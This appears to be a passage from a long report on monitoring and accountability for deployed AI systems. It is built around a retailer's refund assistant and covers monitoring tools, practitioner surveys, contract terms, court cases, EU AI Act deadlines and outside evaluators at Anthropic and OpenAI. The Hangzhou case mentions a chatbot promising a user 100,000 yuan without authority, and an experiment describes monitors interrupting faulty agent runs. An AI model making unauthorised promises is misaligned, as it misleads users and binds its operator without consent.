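| Change detection | Commonly supported | Drift tests in older machine-learning tools; thresholds and alerts in all three families | Tests on the error rate itself, overall and by segment |
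| Causal diagnosis | Possible with extra work | Trace inspection, correlations and comparisons of groups | Replays, and tests that undo one change at a time |
| Matched outcomes | Possible with extra work | Dashboards that show business figures beside technical ones | Join keys, a waiting period and a comparison group |
| Evidence an outsider can check | Missing | Compliance logs and access controls | Hashes sent to an outsider; disclosure by the provider |

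An alert threshold can't replace a forecast. If the retailer sets an alarm at 3%, it will learn when the error rate passes 3%, but not how well its tests before release predicted that rate. To judge the tests, it needs to have written down what error rate it expected and under which conditions.

Quality grades can also mislead if a platform displays them uncorrected. A dashboard using the model grader from the earlier example would show more than double the true error rate.

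Naveed and colleagues also counted how many sources report each monitoring problem and how many offer something that addresses at least part of it:

| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding a cause that could lie in any of several components | 31 | A few |
| Unclear ownership and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Correct labels that arrive late or never | 15 | 8 |
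| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
| No accepted standards | 9 | 2 |
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Results that are hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |

The pattern likely exists partly because a vendor can sell the same drift test to every customer, whereas linking a trace to a refund depends on each customer's own databases. The right-hand column probably overstates coverage, because a product counts even if it addresses only a small part of the problem, and many of the sources are vendors describing their own products.

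### What practitioners told NIST

Some of the same gaps appear in NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with companies, researchers and government agencies, and groups its findings into six categories of monitoring.

Participants said there are no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools. One asked whether commercial tools were available and whether anyone had assessed them. Others asked how to set a baseline for normal performance and how large a deviation should trigger action. Some said it was unclear what an organisation should do once it detects an anomaly. Participants mostly wanted to know how to measure whether a system still works as intended, but for compliance they were more often unsure what to measure.

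Fragmented logs are partly a technical problem, since a system's parts may run on many machines, each with its own records. Poor information sharing has more to do with incentives. A provider often doesn't know how customers use its model unless they tell it, and customers can't see inside the model. Participants pointed out that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have reasons to hide facts that make them look bad.

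Another participant said that their organisation couldn't easily build shared monitoring tools because metrics were calculated differently for each use of AI. A refund error has little in common with a bad summary of a legal document, so even with a good general platform, each team has to define what counts as a failure.

The NIST report is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is, and NIST didn't test any tools. The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and the search for papers ended that June, so the report doesn't cover how much products have improved since.

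### Little evidence that the tools work

Of the 94 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of these evaluated it in live production, while 24 used stored data or controlled tests and 45 reported no formal evaluation. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites.

Vendors do publish figures. Sentry, for example, says that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its product, and reports a 10–15% productivity increase and 20–30% faster incident resolution. Without a description of the measurement method, a buyer can't tell whether the product caused these effects. Independent comparisons may also be hard to get. The reviewers had a rule to exclude websites whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors, which suggests that some vendors impose such terms.

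Wang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on what monitoring adds. They gave an agent 32 small office tasks, such as choosing and updating the right order for a refund, and ran each task three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they planted a fault by altering one decision, for instance by making the agent select the wrong order. A run passed only if the final result was correct and the agent had done nothing unsafe.

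| What the system did about faults | Correct final result | No unsafe action | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Tried to repair the result after a failed final check | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Also monitored each run and interrupted it when something looked wrong | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Also identified the step that caused the fault | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Repairs at the end fixed almost every final result, but they couldn't undo an update to the wrong order. Interrupting the agent earlier prevented many of those updates. The last improvement, from 85.4% to 87.5%, is a difference of only two runs and could be due to chance.

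The monitor detected all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms in the 24 normal ones. It would probably do worse on real failures, which are more varied than planted ones and often harder to recognise. But stopping an agent early should help in real systems too. If the refund assistant pays a customer twice, an alarm the next morning comes too late to prevent the second payment.

### How teams check quality in practice

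*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Both were conducted between April and November 2025. Among the 31 practitioners who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used model graders, often alongside people. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring in production.

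Many of the teams find out slowly whether an agent was right. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, and its mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. Coding agents are an exception because their code can be run against tests that pass or fail.

Some teams already combine model graders with human review. The grader gives each response a confidence score, and experts check the responses with low scores plus a random sample of those with high scores, which can reveal mistakes that the grader was confident about. To estimate an overall error rate from these checks, a team would have to weight them, as the retailer does with its disputed conversations.

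Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events, and they caution against treating their percentages as estimates for all agents. Even with a random sample of 31, the 74% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Teams that collect evaluation results can't always act on them. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products with language models. Some teams had plenty of evaluation data but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model was at fault. Seventeen of the 19 collected user feedback, but several doubted the value of simple ratings. One participant who works on legal research said that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several possible failures occurred. These findings are hard to reconcile with the 30 sources that supposedly help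 people interpret and act on monitoring results.

The same paper cites a survey by Nahar and colleagues with 332 responses from Microsoft, in which only 36.3% reported having proper ways to evaluate their AI features and 76.6% of the testing effort was manual. Commey also writes that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of outputs in production beyond error rates and response times, but gives no figures. These findings suggest that many teams had the basic tools but lacked a reliable measure of quality, though all the survey evidence is at least a year old and practice may have improved since.

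### Which gaps engineering can close

Ordinary programming can close several of the gaps. A vendor could add a form for storing forecasts and automatically compare them with live results. The retailer can put its configuration record number and order numbers on every trace. Naveed and colleagues recommend identifiers that follow a request through every layer, from data preparation to the final outcome, which would also help engineers find causes. Somebody has to maintain these additions as the system changes.

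Missing labels are harder to deal with. No software can report an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and the retailer needs some human grades even with the best statistical methods.

Other gaps exist because the retailer lacks access to the provider's systems. It can detect that an endpoint has changed, but only the provider knows what changed. Wang and colleagues suggest recording a model's internal signals, such as its token probabilities, to catch mistakes earlier. A company can do this if it runs an open-weight model, but if it rents a model, it gets only the signals the provider chooses to return. Laws or contracts could give the retailer and its auditor more access, which a better dashboard can't do.

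People also disagree about what counts as a good result. Van der Maden and colleagues mention that the Google team behind NotebookLM tried to measure whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining and found that ordinary rating scales didn't work. Refunds are easier to judge because there is a written policy, but the retailer still has to settle the unclear cases, choose how many false alarms to tolerate and decide who may switch the assistant off. A vendor can offer default alarm settings, but these decisions belong to the retailer.

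### Would existing tools be enough if teams used them well?

The interviews give some support to the view that the tools are fine and teams just need to configure them properly. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changes in how teams work that they say require no new tools. One of their participants links every test to a specific requirement, so a failed test immediately shows which requirement the product doesn't meet. Rao and colleagues also raise the possibility that people are overlooking useful monitoring methods from fields outside AI.

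The summary fault is a fair test of this argument. Suppose the retailer uses an existing platform and labels each trace with the configuration record number and whether the harness summarised the chat. If staff grade ten summarised chats a day, the CUSUM method described earlier would raise an alarm after about two days on average. Engineers would then use the traces to find the missing purchase date, and could confirm the cause by replaying chats with the old summaries. Current software can do all of this, so the sceptic is right about many faults in the retailer's own system.

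However, the retailer has to choose those labels before the fault appears. If nobody thought to record which chats the harness had summarised, the fault would be much harder to find. According to Naveed and colleagues, software does most of the detection and alerting, but people still mostly choose what to measure. A team with a good platform can therefore still monitor the wrong things.

Even well-configured tools can't show the retailer what the provider changed, supply labels that don't exist, or give an auditor independent evidence that the logs were complete. The retailer also has to set up a comparison group before it can estimate the assistant's effect on customers. Many companies probably won't connect their forecasts, traces and refunds if they have to do it by hand, so better default features would help even where current tools are sufficient in principle.

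Before buying a platform, the retailer can test it with a known fault, as Naveed and colleagues recommend for evaluating monitoring in general. It could replay 5,000 old chats with the faulty summaries and load the traces into the product. About 40 of the chats would be long enough to need a summary, and about 13 of those would end in a wrong decision, compared with about one normally. A product that shows only the overall error rate would report a rise from 2% to about 2.24%, too small to distinguish from chance. A more useful product would flag the summarised chats without the retailer specifying where to look. The retailer should also load a replay with the old summaries to see how often the product reports a problem that isn't there.

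## Who must answer for a failure, and with what evidence

Even a complete trace doesn't settle who should answer for a wrong refund decision. The provider and the retailer each see only part of what happened, and the observability vendor holds the traces but usually doesn't know what the right decision would have been.

### Who knows what, and who can act

| Link | Who can produce the evidence | Who can act | Who should answer |
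|---|---|---|---|
| Test claim | The retailer for its replay and regression cases; the provider for its tests of the model | The retailer, by holding back a release | The retailer for the assistant; the provider for what it published about the model |
| Configuration | The retailer for the prompt, harness, tools and policy index; the provider for weights, precision, servers and filters | Whoever made the change | Whoever made the change |
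| Runtime behaviour | The retailer and its observability vendor for traces; the provider for serving logs | The retailer, by pausing the assistant; the provider, by rolling back a change | The retailer; also the vendor, if it lost traces it had agreed to keep |
| Outcome | The retailer, from payments and complaints; the customer, from screenshots | The retailer, by paying the refund | The retailer |

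The last column is a judgement about who could have prevented each failure. The retailer should still answer to the customer for every failure in the table, because it chose to let an assistant decide her refund and she has no contract with the provider. The retailer can then demand an explanation from the provider. In Bovens's terms, the retailer is an actor accountable to the customer and also the forum to which the provider is accountable.

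Anthropic's misrouting bug of 2025 shows why neither a model's provider nor a company using the model can fully account for a failure alone. A company using Sonnet 4 at the time could have seen that some answers were bad, but only Anthropic could see which servers had produced them. Only the company could find out whether its customers had lost anything.

### Terms to ask for in a contract

The retailer needs notice of changes, access to logs and help with investigations. The notice clause should cover only a short list of changes: a new snapshot behind an existing name, a change in numerical precision, a new filter or added prompt, and anything that the provider's own tests show to affect answers. Notice of every change would be useless, because a large provider may change its servers many times a day. The provider should also keep the old version available for about a month, for replays.

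The most useful contract term for logs is probably one that requires a request identifier. The provider returns an identifier with each reply and records which configuration handled the request, and the retailer stores the identifier in the trace. The provider also has to keep its records long enough to cover late complaints. If it deletes them after 30 days and complaints arrive evenly over 90 days, two thirds of complaints will come too late. The retailer should therefore be able to ask the provider to preserve particular records as soon as an alarm goes off, before anyone complains. The retailer's observability vendor should agree to export complete traces in a usable format and to report any it lost.

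Help with investigations should mean a named contact, a deadline and answers to specific questions, such as whether a fault affected request 7731. If the provider won't show its evidence to a customer, it could show it to an auditor both sides accept.

A small retailer may get none of this, because large providers mostly offer standard terms. Those terms often cap what the provider will pay, so the retailer could recover little even if it proved that the provider caused a failure. The retailer can still compare published terms before choosing a provider, or run an open-weight model and keep the serving logs itself.

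### When a customer takes the matter to court

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page that said so.

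Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read that page. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt had to show only that the error happened and that relying on it was reasonable, not explain why the chatbot made it. The ruling concerned a small sum and binds no other court, but its reasoning fits the refund assistant well because the assistant also tells customers about the company's own policy.

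Other courts have had to decide about different parties:

- In *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against a company whose software screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that the supplier could be liable as the employers' agent.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over a teenager's death to proceed against a chatbot company, and against Google as an alleged supplier of part of the product. The companies later agreed to settle, so the court never decided who was liable.
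- In a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim against the company behind a general chatbot. The chatbot had given a user wrong details about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court did not treat that promise as the company's own.

A difference in how the two companies used their chatbots helps reconcile the Hangzhou ruling with *Moffatt*. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about the airline, whereas the Chinese company had not set up its chatbot to make offers on the company's behalf. Neither American decision found liability, but both suggest that a supplier can't assume the deployer will be the only defendant.

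A revised EU directive on product liability will make records more important, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not. The directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as a missing refund.

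### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on monitoring, but they apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of some regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. A shop's refund assistant is not one of the listed uses.

The Act also uses "provider" in its own sense, to mean whoever develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that builds a hiring assistant for its own use on a rented model is therefore both the system provider and the deployer. The model's supplier has separate duties.

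| Articles | Main duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | The system must log events automatically; the system provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 August 2026 for listed uses; 2 August 2027 for products | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer monitors the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and must report risks and suspend use | Same | Same |
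| 72 | The system provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life | 2 August 2026 | No change on paper |
| 73 | The system provider reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026 | No change on paper |

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, gives the delay as 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products.

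The amendments left Articles 72 and 73 at the general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed nearly all the rules that define "high-risk". Most likely, then, these two duties are formally in force but have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

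According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after the relevant date. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A deployer may struggle to tell whether its system is still exempt, since its supplier could replace the underlying model without telling it.

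The amendments also add fines for breaching parts of Article 25, which requires the system provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. From December 2027, a company with a hiring assistant will therefore have a legal basis, which the retailer lacks, for requesting these contract terms.

When one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office generally supervises the system. A national authority normally supervises a system built on somebody else's model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep all relevant data. It can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate.

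Under Article 73, a system provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Any investigator could adopt this rule. A team that can restore the old version exactly can follow it and still make a quick repair.

### Declines too small to report

The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Silent degradation can continue for months without causing any of these.

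Suppose a hiring assistant has the retailer's summary fault, so it loses employment dates in long applications and wrongly rejects 240 more people a week. If those people are a random mix, probably nobody has to report an incident. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the fault may break discrimination law and count as a serious incident. The company would have to measure errors by group to find out which is true.

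Other articles partly cover gradual decline. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life, and the system provider must declare its accuracy. If accuracy falls below the declared level, the system provider may have to correct the system and inform its deployers. But the fault reduces overall accuracy only from 98% to 97.76%, so a system provider that declared "about 98%" could say that nothing had changed.

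Article 72 would require the company to monitor performance, but it sets no minimum sample size, no threshold at which a decline requires action and no deadline for detecting a decline. The European Commission was going to write a binding template for monitoring plans, but under the amendments it will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A flexible plan suits such varied systems, but it also lets a company choose a measure that would miss its system's most likely faults.

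The law is also unclear on how to count many small harms. One wrong refusal of $85 is not serious harm to property, but 10,000 of them might be. Model suppliers must keep their technical documentation up to date for the companies that build on their models, but the Act sets no notice period for a change in behaviour.

### Company postmortems and outside access

Where no law requires disclosure, customers depend on what a company chooses to publish. The postmortems from Anthropic and OpenAI were informative, but each company decided what to investigate and what to publish, and OpenAI's Codex report did not include a bug that one user later found.

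An assessor with inside access can check such a report against the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning, something a reader of the public report could hardly have established.

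Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A committee of the UK Parliament then asked for the full text. On 4 December, White refused on Anthropic's behalf because the details could help competitors, and accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence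 Research and Development at Anthropic*).

Both companies have recently announced closer arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the detailed terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's terms.

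| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Six weeks with a handful of models, their full reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information; nothing about models that it uses only internally |
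| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | What access it asked for and didn't get, and whether the limits affected its conclusions |

As written, Anthropic's October terms are more generous than those for METR's November reports, which let the company redact anything non-public. Only another report can show whether the October terms make more of the evidence public.

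Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. However, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so at least one body with some authority over the company can compare the conclusions with the evidence. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

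In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

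Access to employees matters a lot for finding causes, because an assessor who can read only the documents it asked for may never learn that an engineer removed a workaround in August. Funding can also affect an assessor's independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also says that outside evaluators don't reduce Anthropic's own accountability and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

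These assessors mainly study dangerous abilities, deception and safeguards. They are unlikely to notice that refund chats have got worse, so the retailer still needs its own tests and contract terms.

### An incident account for the refund assistant

An incident account should make clear which statements are based on records and which on reasoning. The following example concerns the customer who complained that the assistant wrongly refused her refund.

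**Wrong refusals in long refund chats, 9–22 November 2026**

On 12 November a customer asked to return an $85 coat (order 61877) she bought 12 days earlier. The assistant refused because it treated the purchase as too old. She disputed this, and a staff member upheld the refusal. The policy allowed returns within 30 days, so both decisions were wrong. We paid the refund on 24 November.

| Status | Finding | Evidence |
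|---|---|---|
| Known | The assistant was running as RA-42, which we released on 9 November with shorter summaries of long chats | Configuration record |
| Known | The summary of her chat left out the purchase date | Trace |
| Known | The member of staff saw the summary but not the order, and had no button to look it up | Saved copy of the review screen |
| Known | RA-42 passed 200 regression cases, none of them long enough to need a summary; we did not repeat the replay of 5,000 chats | Test reports |
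| Known | The assistant made 505 wrong decisions in 1,600 summarised chats, including 480 refusals | Staff graded all 1,600 |
| Inferred | The missing date caused her refusal | In replays, the assistant refused 13 times out of 20 with the original summary and never in 20 with the date added |
| Inferred | About 470 of the 505 errors would not have happened under RA-41 | The old error rate of 2% would have produced about 32 |
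| Inferred | A change at our provider on 11 November made little or no difference | Replays of 100 chats with the old and new models |
| Unrecoverable | Which server and software handled her request | Our provider does not disclose this |
| Unrecoverable | Why the assistant did not look up the order again | We have only a summary of its reasoning, which would not prove the cause anyway |
| Unrecoverable | How many customers phoned about a refusal | Phone records had no order numbers |

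*Repair:* On 23 November we released RA-43, which puts the purchase date in every summary. We have offered refunds to all 480 customers.

The head of customer operations answers to customers and to our auditor. The manager who approved RA-42 answers for releasing it without testing it on long chats, and for the review screen. The member of staff does not answer for the refusal.

The replays used the late-November model, so the finding about her refusal is strong but not certain. If the retailer had listed that finding as known, an auditor would have had no reason to ask how the replay worked. The unrecoverable findings are also useful because two of them suggest repairs: adding order numbers to phone records and getting a request identifier from the provider.

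### Does more logging put the blame on staff?

The log of this incident shows that a named member of staff upheld a wrong refusal, and a manager under pressure could present that as human error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

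More logging can produce detailed evidence about junior staff but little about the people who set their workload. Software records every click on a review screen automatically, while a decision to halve the review team may be made in a meeting with no minutes. Staff who know this may protect themselves, for instance by escalating every case.

With fewer records, blame would probably still fall on whoever handled the case last, and that person would have no evidence in their defence. In this incident, the saved copy of the review screen cleared the member of staff. Records can also show that someone raised a concern and a superior overruled it, as when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

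So the retailer should record what each person did and what they were able to do, including what information was on the screen, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to overrule or stop the assistant. It should log management decisions in the same system, including who approved a release, closed an alarm or cut the review team. Article 26 of the AI Act applies a similar principle to high-risk systems by requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

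The objection remains strong where managers both control the logs and decide whom to discipline. Staff need to be able to see the records about themselves and add their own account before anyone assigns responsibility. A retailer that wants honest reports of mistakes should also keep review-screen data out of routine performance ratings.
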